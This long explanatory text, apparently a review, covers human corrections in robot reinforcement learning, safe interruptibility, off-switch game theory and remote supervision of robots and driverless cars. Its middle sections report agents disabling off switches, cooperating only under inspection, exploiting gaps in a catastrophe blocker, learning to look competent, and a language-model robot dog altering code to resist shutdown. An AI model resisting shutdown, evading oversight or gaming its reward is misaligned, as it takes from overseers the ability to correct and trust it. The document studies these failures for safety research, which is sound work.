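
### Corrections in reinforcement learning

The DAgger methods train a policy to copy the person, including hesitation and slow movements. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and corrections show it where the reward can be found. (A designer can also count each intervention as a penalty, which creates problems of its own.)

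Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system of this kind called HIL-SERL. A classifier trained on camera images gives a reward of 1 when the task is finished and 0 otherwise. The software learns a value Q(s, a) for each action by moving it towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the policy's next action. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so quick success is worth more than slow success. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values. If the operator rescues the robot with a clumsy movement, the policy can learn that this part of the workspace leads to success and later find a smoother way through it.

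The system has two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects the robot's experience. Corrections go into both, while the policy's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store. If the first holds 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, training uses each corrected step 11 times as often as a step the robot took alone.

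Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train policies for 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card, mounting a car dashboard and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took 6. The comparison policies, most of them trained with HG-DAgger on a similar amount of human help, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. That average is about 54% without two fast tasks in which corrections were impractical and the comparison policies had only demonstrations to copy. The HIL-SERL policies took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the comparison policies.

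Operators intervened often at first, but the proportion of steps under human control fell to zero as training went on. With HG-DAgger, the proportion did not fall steadily. To find out how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues also trained policies with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. These policies succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task and never on the dashboard task, but they still flipped an object in a pan every time. Each policy performs one task in one workspace, so the perfect scores don't show how a general-purpose robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

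How the operator intervenes also affects the learning. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because the software then overestimates the value of the robot's situation. If the operator finishes cleaning the weld every time the brush slips, then in the recordings, slips will be followed by a clean weld, although the robot could not have cleaned it alone. Luo and colleagues recommend giving short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore the rest of the time.

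### RECAP and the π∗0.6 model

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, corrections and practice in a much larger model. They used a method called RECAP to train this vision-language-action model, also named π∗0.6. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots, describes the corrections as coaching.

A separate network, the value function, estimates how many steps the robot still needs to finish the task. The software uses it to judge each action by what happens over the next N steps:

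A = R_before − N − R_after

Here R_before and R_after are the estimated numbers of remaining steps at the start and end of that period. A is called the advantage, and N is 50. Suppose the estimate is 400 steps when the robot reaches for a sleeve. If the estimate falls to 330 over the next 50 steps, the advantage is 20, so the robot has progressed faster than expected. If it falls only to 380, the advantage is −30.

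During training, RECAP labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns to produce either kind of action, depending on the label. After deployment, the policy always receives the positive label as part of its input, so it should produce the better kind. This allows RECAP to learn from failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

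Corrections are an exception. Amin and colleagues always label them positive, whatever the value function estimates, because they assume that experts always correct well. Elsewhere they concede that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle things such as overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while practice refines the details.

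The robots made double espressos, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In longer runs, a robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

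The amount of human help varied by task. For the boxes, each of two training rounds consisted of 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, so operators intervened in 37.5% of attempts. Their share of the working time would be smaller, since a correction takes up only part of an attempt. Output per hour fell after the first round but doubled after the second. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections in two rounds of 300 attempts, and output rose by 50%. In a stricter test, which required folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections.

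These results show that practice without corrections can improve a policy that already works fairly well. They don't show how much corrections contributed to the results on the box task, because the runs with and without corrections involved different tasks. In all the runs, people also did other work, such as judging whether each attempt had succeeded and resetting the scene.

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published reports from companies that use its models, including Ultra, whose robots pack orders in warehouses. One Ultra robot running π0.6, the model on which π∗0.6 is based, worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this figure is a share of time, a person still controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Another company, Weave, found that adding its own data to the model's early training halved the number of interventions.

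### Newer methods

Work in 2026 has concentrated on learning more from each correction and needing fewer of them. *UniIntervene* (2026) assigns much of the correcting to a second model, which estimates whether the robot's current action is productive and, if not, steers the robot back to a more promising situation. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. A person still handles the remaining cases, which may be the hardest.

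A person who takes over a humanoid has to control a whole body and two dexterous hands, so the corrections are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. RECAP labels every correction as good, whereas *ROVE* (2026) uses a learned value function to extract a better policy from corrections of mixed quality. ROVE outperformed the methods it was compared with and continued to improve over several rounds.

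In *BEE* (2026), the main vision-language-action model stays fixed, and a separate model learns to correct its proposals. For each correction, the system stores both what the operator did and what the main model had proposed:

Δ = a_h − a_r

If the model proposed moving two centimetres to the left and the operator moved one centimetre to the right, the difference, Δ, is three centimetres to the right. The correction model learns these differences, so the robot can use them while the main model keeps its ability to carry out long tasks. BEE had the highest success rate on every task in its comparison and the lowest rate of human intervention on all the real-world tasks.

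BEE is perhaps the strongest of the three on these results, but the tests used different robots and tasks, so ranking the methods would be premature. Success rates recorded during training can also mislead, because an operator may have rescued some attempts. Luo and colleagues suspect that this inflated their HG-DAgger results. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares several such methods on five tasks with a real arm, and measures success more fairly by testing the final policies separately, without human help.

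### What corrections leave out

An operator usually takes over after something goes wrong. Suppose the robot misjudges the current and the brush begins to drift. The operator notices two seconds later, when the brush is three centimetres off, and guides it back. HG-DAgger records only the recovery, so the policy learns to correct the drift but not to prevent it. The robot may end up drifting and recovering repeatedly, which looks competent but wastes time.

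Reinforcement learning can do more to correct the cause of an error because it also uses the seconds before the takeover. In RECAP, the estimated time to completion rises as the brush drifts, so the actions that caused the drift tend to receive negative labels. BEE records the rejected proposal, which shows what the robot was about to do when the operator intervened, but that proposal may look reasonable if the decisive error came earlier, such as a bad angle of approach.

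Operators also differ in when they intervene. A nervous operator takes over when the brush is one centimetre off, while a relaxed one waits until it is four centimetres off. The nervous operator therefore provides many examples of correcting small errors but hardly any of correcting large ones, and the relaxed operator does the reverse. A policy trained only by the nervous operator may not recover from a large error, even though it was trained on more corrections.

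*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that even a single expert may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, because people act on memory as well as on the present situation. For example, an operator who has just seen the brush snag on a bolt may lift it higher at the next weld. A policy that receives only the current image lacks the information that would explain why one correction lifts the brush and another doesn't.

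Corrections, like demonstrations, are hard for a robot to copy if the operator acted on something its sensors missed. A remote operator may also miss something the robot senses. If the robot detects contact through a force sensor but the operator has only video, the operator may "correct" a movement that was right.

These weaknesses matter more for copying than for reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that reinforcement learning's advantage grows as corrections get worse, and they expect corrections to be worse on more complex tasks. But this advantage depends on a reliable reward. If the classifier counts a half-inserted memory card as a success, the policy will learn to stop halfway.

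### Choosing the training data for a fleet

Beyerer and colleagues advise logging everything and choosing the training data afterwards, which is realistic for the missions they have in mind. A team that sends one robot into a damaged building a few times a year can watch all the video, and it has reason to choose carefully because each mission produces so little data.

A fleet produces far more data. Suppose 100 robots each work an eight-hour shift, and a person controls them for 3.6% of that time, as Ultra's figure might suggest. If each robot's cameras produce 15 megabits of video a second, the day's log is about 5.4 terabytes, which a company can store. Watching all 800 hours at normal speed would take 100 reviewers an eight-hour shift, one reviewer per robot.

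Watching only the corrections is much more practical, because they add up to about 29 hours, or less than four reviewers' work. But to find out what caused an error, a reviewer also has to see what happened before the takeover. If a typical correction lasts six seconds and the reviewer also watches the ten seconds before it, the total is about 77 hours, and the company needs ten reviewers.

The advice also requires time to choose. RECAP allows that time because it collects a batch of data, retrains the model and repeats the process. HIL-SERL updates the policy while the operator is still correcting the robot, so a bad correction can affect the robot's behaviour within the same session. Engineers could remove the correction from the log afterwards and retrain, but they would lose much of the speed that makes the method attractive.

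The data chosen for training should include failed attempts, because a value function needs them to recognise failure. RECAP keeps whole episodes whether or not an operator intervened. For a fleet, it is better for people to judge whether attempts and corrections were good, and for software to label the individual actions. People should also decide what the robot must not learn from, such as a correction that was fast but unsafe. RECAP's reward depends only on success and time, so it would not reflect the danger unless the reviewers marked the attempt as a failure.

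Reviewing only the corrections would miss errors that neither the operator nor the robot noticed. Reviewing a random sample of the robots' unsupervised work could reveal some of these. Watching 5% of that work would take about 39 hours a day, which would require five more reviewers.

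## Can a robot learn to avoid being interrupted?

Stopping a robot usually lowers the reward it collects, so a robot that learns by trial and error may come to favour behaviour that leads to fewer interruptions. Its engineers often want this, because a robot that keeps its brush on the weld gives the operator little reason to step in. But the robot could also reduce interruptions by working where the camera can't see the brush, or by disabling the stop button. It could learn to do this just because it earned more reward that way during training, without any fear of being switched off.

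*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a mild case in which a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although fetching boxes is the more important job.

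### Two ways of valuing a route

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. A completed trip on route A is worth 10, but the operator cuts short half the trips there, and those are worth 0. A trip on route B is worth 6, and nobody interrupts it. If the robot includes the interrupted trips in its estimate, it values route A at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and switches to B, but if it ignores them, it values A at 10 and keeps using it.

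Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though people keep interrupting it. Such a robot learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. They treat an interruption as a change in the robot's behaviour, not in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, a separate stopping policy takes over, so the recording looks as if the robot had chosen to stop.

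Whether a robot has this property depends on how it updates its values. Like HIL-SERL, two standard algorithms called Q-learning and Sarsa learn a value Q(s, a) for each action by moving it towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best possible next action a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the next action a′ that the robot actually carries out

In this example, γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. Halfway along route A, the robot can continue, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning uses the better of these, so its target for choosing route A is 10 even on trips that the operator cuts short. Sarsa's target is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, an average of 5. If both estimates start at 10 and each update moves them a tenth of the way to the target, one interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate to 9 and leaves Q-learning's at 10.

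Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses a next action drawn from the robot's own policy, regardless of what the operator made the robot do. Route A therefore keeps its value of 10.

The result also depends on what the robot records. If the operator stops the robot but the log still records "continue", then continuing appears to be worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and Q-learning also assigns route A a value of 5. Engineers therefore have to log the action the robot carried out, not the one it proposed. This is harder if somebody picks the robot up and carries it away, because being carried isn't one of the robot's own actions.

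A robot that ignores interruptions can earn less. If the operator keeps cutting short half the trips, the robot earns 5 on average by staying on route A when it could earn 6 on route B. Ignoring interruptions makes sense if they will end with training. But if rain will always stop half the trips, route B is better, and the robot should take the interruptions into account.

### What the proof assumes

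Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa are safely interruptible in a world with a finite number of situations, where the robot can get from any situation to any other. The proof also requires rewards that stay within fixed limits, learning updates that shrink at a suitable rate, and a robot that tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

Real robots don't meet most of these conditions. Camera images vary almost without limit, and a robot that falls off a pier may never get back to where it was. Nobody would let a robot try every action, even once. A neural network shares its parameters between situations, whereas the proof assumes a separate value for each. The proof also concerns the long run, so it doesn't limit how much a robot avoids interruptions in its first month.

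The need to explore has an awkward consequence. Suppose the delivery robot can sense that somebody has pressed the button. "Halfway, with the button pressed" is then a situation of its own, and if the robot always stops there, it never finds out what continuing would have been worth. The theorem therefore requires the robot to ignore the button occasionally. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give, a press at step t takes effect with probability

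1 − c/log t

where c is a positive number no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the button would fail 14% of the time at step 1,000 and still 7% of the time at step 1,000,000. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a heavy robot near people.

### Algorithms that get round the supervisor

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four algorithms in a small artificial world. The agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and could either do it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there,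 the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

| Algorithm | What it learned to do | Usual reward | Off switch, in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Try to exploit the flaw for real, and get caught | −3 | Left alone |
| Modified Sarsa | Try to exploit the flaw for real, and get caught | −3 | Left alone |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Exploit the flaw in simulation, where nobody checks | 1 | Disabled |
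| Evolution strategies | Work properly in simulation and exploit the flaw for real | 3 | Disabled |

Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep whatever earns the most reward. In all 100 training runs, this produced an agent that only appeared cooperative when the supervisor checked it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

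Whether an algorithm learns to ignore interruptions depends on which next action its update uses, the one its policy would choose or the one that took place. Orseau and Armstrong gave the common explanation that Q-learning is safe because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one the robot follows. But in the experiment, the modified Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. HIL-SERL's update also uses the policy's own choice, so it should behave more like the modified Sarsa, although these proofs don't cover its neural networks.

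An algorithm that ignores interruptions may also ignore damage. In another test, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which then made many of its movements random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it. By the same logic, a robot that learns as if its commands always take effect has no reason to protect its motors.

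Interruptions can disturb even a policy that has finished learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of earlier observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating with observations from a flight path that the policy didn't choose. This made collisions more likely after the policy regained control. They tested three designs that give the policy information about the interruption, and the best one cut these collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. A robot may therefore need to remember an interruption, even if it shouldn't count it as a loss.

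### Interventions as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and trains the robot to avoid interventions. The robot receives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. There is no separate reward for the task.

RLIF suits operators who can recognise a mistake but not correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a crash. RLIF teaches the car to avoid getting into that position rather than to copy the braking. On a real robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It reached a 100% success rate within six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

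The timing of the interventions matters a lot. In one simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a pen, and the simulated expert scored only about 10 on a scale where the reference expert scored 100. With this poor expert, RLIF reached 64 and HG-DAgger 29, but RLIF reached only 28 when the interventions came at random. The simulated expert used a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing to decide when to step in, so it could judge the robot much better than it could do the task itself. As Luo and colleagues made that estimate less accurate, the learned policy got worse.

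With RLIF, the robot therefore learns to do the job well if the operator can see what matters and intervenes because the work is bad. Otherwise it could learn only to look competent. Suppose the inspection robot can either brush a weld properly or skim over it, and the two look the same on video. The brush sometimes slips during proper brushing, so the operator intervenes on 5% of strokes, compared with 1% for skimming. The average reward per stroke is −0.05 for brushing and −0.01 for skimming, so the robot learns to skim. Doing nothing would earn an even higher reward, unless the operator also intervenes when the robot is idle.

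The peg and cloth tasks offer little opportunity for this, because anyone watching can see whether the robot has succeeded. For less visible work, engineers could add a reward for results that somebody checks later, for example by looking at photographs of the cleaned weld. Operators could also record why they intervened, so that a stop counts against the robot if its brush was scratching the steel but not if a diver swam past.

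### Blocking dangerous actions during training

A penalty teaches a robot to avoid an action only after the robot has tried that action or a similar one, which is too late if the action can kill somebody. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person block catastrophic actions before they took effect. They tested this on three Atari video games, where they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

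For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the program proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at normal speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate was 50 times lower than without oversight, but it didn't reach zero. An earlier version of the blocker had failed badly. The program could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and after 16 million frames it discovered that the blocker didn't intervene if the program waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. It found this gap by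 random exploration, but the effect was the same as deliberate deception. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

Penalties without blocking never fully worked, because the Pong program kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause it again to relearn. Saunders and colleagues therefore leave the blocker running permanently.

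The cost in human time is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But a program that has already learned to avoid the catastrophe attempts it only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that program would take 110 days of continuous watching. A better robot is therefore more expensive to supervise in this way, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a more complicated game would need at least a year.

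The person must also be able to react in time. Over a link with a 3-second delay, an operator can block an action only if the robot waits for approval. A trained blocker could run on the robot and avoid the delay, but no person would be there to correct it when the robot encountered new situations.

### The off-switch game

A robot might also accept correction because it is uncertain what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot whose goal is to maximise an action's value to a person, U, without knowing what U is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait, so that the person can switch it off. A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth

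E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The right-hand side is the better of acting immediately and switching off.

Suppose the inspection robot estimates a 60% chance that hard brushing is worth 10, because it removes the growth, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because it ruins the paint. On average, acting immediately is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. If the robot's estimate had no uncertainty, waiting would gain it nothing.

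People also make mistakes. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting immediately as long as e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that hard brushing is good, the limit falls to 5%. A confident robot with a fallible operator may therefore have a reason to bypass the switch, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a fallible human, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

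The main objection is that the person may not know what the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1 and −1 on version 2, while running new code is worth −5 on version 1 and 5 on version 2. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving only on version 2, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

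Remote operators are often in this position, because the robot may detect a contact force that the video doesn't show, while the operator has information about the mission that the robot lacks. If the robot can send everything it observes, the operator can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication can make the robot defer less than it would with none, so a better link won't necessarily solve the problem.

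*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the incentive can disappear if engineers make errors in the robot's model of human values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that treats its goal as settled. Robots trained with HIL-SERL or RLIF are such agents because their reward is fixed. The argument fits a shared-control robot that keeps a probability for each cup better, but that robot is uncertain only about which cup the operator wants.

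### Tests on physical robots

No one appears to have published a test of whether repeated interruptions teach a physical robot to avoid them. Luo and colleagues used a real arm for RLIF, but they measured its success at the task. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an arm two ways of doing a job, interrupt it half the times it uses the better one, and see which it uses more often after the interruptions end.

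Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports the closest physical experiment, though the language model it tested was not learning from interruptions. The model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room that contained a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Telling it to allow shutdown made this rarer but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

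The cause of shutdown resistance is disputed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found in software tests that the behaviour depended on the wording of the instructions. Even so, some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. According to a project report published by BlueDot, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained earlier software results better than self-preservation did.

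*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. A switch that cut power to the motors would have stopped the robot dog whatever the model did to the code. But a robot with such a switch could still learn to stay out of the operator's view. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends Orseau and Armstrong's idea to several agents, describes installing a kill switch as "no technical challenge" compared with training an agent not to avoid it.

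## What does the person do when the robot is given tasks instead of movements?

In task-level control, the operator specifies a task, and the robot breaks it into steps, carries them out and reports the result. It then waits for a new task or continues with the next one on its list. The operator chooses the tasks, checks the results and deals with anything the robot couldn't do.

### How a task turns into movements

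In scripted control, a person fixes the steps before the robot starts. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2009 Canadian Space Agency experiment that came close to this. An astronaut on the International Space Station used a rover on Earth to look for unusually warm or cold spots. The astronaut studied the rover's data, wrote a sequence of commands and sent it as a single file. The rover found its own way to each target, but the astronaut couldn't intervene after sending the file. The rover completed six such sequences in three hours.

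A robot that accepts tasks has to work out the steps itself. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rollin' Justin does this. The robot, built by DLR, the German Aerospace Center, is a humanoid with two arms, four-fingered hands and a wheeled base. Its database contains "action templates" for each kind of object. One part of a template lists the conditions an action requires and the effects it will have, and the other lists the movements.

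If the goal is to have an apple on the table, the planning software looks for a chain of actions where each makes the next one possible. The robot might drive to the apple, grasp it, drive to the table and put it down. The software then calculates the movements. If the arm can't reach the apple with one grasp, the software tries another, and if no grasp works, it looks for a different chain.

The planner, unlike a fixed script, can adapt if somebody moves the apple, once the robot has seen its new position. But the planner can use only the actions and objects that engineers have described. Justin also recognises objects by printed markers, which would not help in a collapsed building.

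Learned models could replace much of this hand-built knowledge, and Bauer and colleagues expect to redesign their system to use them. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about what the operator does in task-level control than about learned planning.

### Commanding one robot from orbit

In 2017 and 2018, five astronauts on the space station used a tablet computer to command Rollin' Justin in a mock Martian solar farm near Munich. DLR and the European Space Agency (ESA) called the experiment METERON SUPVIS Justin. The signals travelled through relay satellites, which caused a round-trip delay of about 820 milliseconds (Lii, Riecke and colleagues, 2018, *The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker?*).

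The tablet showed live video from the robot's camera, with an outline drawn around every object the robot knew. The astronaut tapped an object and chose from a short list of things the robot could do with it. Some commands also required a detail, such as a destination on the map or a new angle for a solar panel. If an outline didn't line up with the object in the video, the astronaut could tell that the robot had the wrong position and needed recalibrating.

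The three four-hour sessions became steadily harder. In the first, astronauts had the robot survey the site, read data and restart equipment. In the second it adjusted and wiped solar panels, and in the third it fetched and installed a component. DLR's *So far and yet so near* (2018) describes smoke rising during the third session from a unit that Alexander Gerst was assembling with the robot's help.

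The crew completed all six task scenarios. They found the system easy to use and reported no significant mental workload. All five thought one person could manage a team of robots this way. One crew member with no prior knowledge of the system took part spontaneously and finished the task quickly with a colleague's guidance.

These are good results, but five people are a small group, and the astronauts did not repeat the tasks under direct control. Because every scenario succeeded, the experiment couldn't show which tasks were too hard. The low workload in orbit also depended partly on staff at a control centre on the ground, who removed irrelevant commands from the astronauts' lists.

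In KONTUR-2, an earlier and roughly comparable experiment, cosmonauts used a force-feedback joystick to control similar robots directly, over a link with a delay of only 20 to 30 milliseconds. They could feel a handshake with a person on Earth, but some found this mentally and physically tiring. Lii and colleagues estimate that people can keep up direct control for 20 to 30 minutes before their performance declines. They recommend direct control for unfamiliar situations and task-level control for long, repetitive work with known objects.

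NASA had also tested task-level commands in its Surface Telerobotics experiments. Three astronauts took turns directing a rover as it surveyed a site, deployed a simulated radio telescope and inspected the result. According to Schmaus and colleagues, the rover's ability to detect hazards reduced the astronauts' mental workload. This supports the DLR findings with a different robot and team.

The crew of SUPVIS Justin had two main complaints. Some command names were ambiguous, so they suggested adding optional descriptions. All four astronauts in the first two sessions also wanted more levels of control. A higher level would combine several actions into one command, and a lower one would let them move the robot's hand directly when the robot couldn't solve a problem alone.

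### Commanding a team

DLR and ESA added the lower level in Surface Avatar, a series of experiments from 2022 to 2025. The astronaut could choose a task on the screen, use a joystick to drive a robot or turn its head, or move its arm using a hand controller with force feedback. The round-trip delay was about 800 milliseconds, and the link carried 4 megabits a second in each direction.

Even the manual modes included some help. To drive Justin, the astronaut moved a virtual copy of the robot on the screen. The copy responded without the delay, and the real robot followed it. Justin also slowed down near obstacles. If Justin was holding an object when the astronaut switched to manual control of the arm, its hand stayed locked until the astronaut unlocked it, so that Justin wouldn't drop the object.

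A task command ended manual control immediately, but during a task, Justin ignored manual commands until it had finished the current action. An astronaut who saw it reaching for the wrong container therefore couldn't take control of the arm right away, the way an operator does in a corrective intervention.

The series began with Justin alone and used three robots at a time in 2023 and 2024. ESA's *Controlling a robot team from space* describes how Jeanette Epps and Tracy Dyson worked with Justin, a rover called Interact and a small four-legged robot called Bert. In one exercise, engineers made Justin fail while it was rearranging sample tubes to see how the astronaut would solve the problem. In July 2024, the crew received a goal instead of a list of steps. They had to collect samples with the rover and bring them to a mock lander, where Justin would pick them up and analyse them. They solved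 problems without help from the ground.

Jonny Kim commanded four robots in the final session on 24 July 2025. ESA's four-legged robot Spot searched for sample containers by itself and took them to a transfer station. Kim then used both task commands and direct control to have Justin carry them to the lander. According to ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*, Spot once failed to grasp a container, detected the failure and succeeded on the second try. It also waited for Justin to clear the station before fetching the next container. In earlier sessions, Interact had needed full remote control, so one robot usually stood still while the astronaut drove another.

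In the second half of the session, Interact carried Bert to a cave, where the team had arranged for one of Bert's legs to jam. Bert used reinforcement learning to find a new gait. According to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025), Kim had Bert try different gaits and rated them until Bert found one that worked on three legs. Kim then steered Bert through the cave with the joystick.

Kim completed every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours. Bauer and colleagues report that astronauts also completed every task in the six earlier sessions. These results show that a person can delegate work to one robot while steering another, and that people need direct control even when robots can do much of the work alone. The team chose the objects, the terrain and the faults, so the results don't show how often such robots would need help on Mars.

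Kim's ratings taught Bert which gait worked, but most task commands give a robot little it could use to improve its movements. In two and a half hours of direct control, a system recording 30 times a second would collect 270,000 pairs of observations and actions. An operator giving one task every two minutes would issue only 75 commands in the same time. Those commands could help a planner learn which task to choose next, but to improve its grasp, the robot would have to learn from its own successes and failures, as Spot might from its second attempt.

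### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi is usually given a passenger's trip as its task, and contacts a person only when it can't continue or its software has low confidence in how to proceed. In remote assistance, the person answers a question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a path. The car's software still decides whether and how to act on this input, and it controls the steering and brakes, which the person would control in remote driving.

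Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, described how its remote specialists help them in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. A truck might request help at an unusual road closure. A specialist then gives it information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can find a safe way to do so. The specialist cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora records the sessions and reviews them to improve its product.

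Another company, May Mobility, gives its assistants a similar role. They suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes, in cases that may go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. According to May Mobility's letter, the vehicle must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

Waymo is the largest example. The company has said its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. A narrow exception is a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents, which could move a stopped car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

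Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). At that speed, a car covers about 2.2 metres during a half-second delay. Tesla gave no figures for its own delay, so the distance its cars would travel before a remote command took effect is unknown.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares answers from seven companies. None would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a fleet works alone nearly all the time or depends on frequent advice. Neither side's interpretation is neutral, because the companies have a commercial reason to emphasise their vehicles' independence and Markey was campaigning for stricter oversight.

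The companies that gave average delays reported between about 80 and 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving.

When a person remotely assists a car, their thinking time probably matters more than the network delay. If the assistant takes five seconds to examine a scene and answer, an extra 100 milliseconds in each direction adds only 0.2 seconds, or 4%. In those five seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second travels 25 metres, so even with an instant connection the car would have to check the answer against its current sensor readings.

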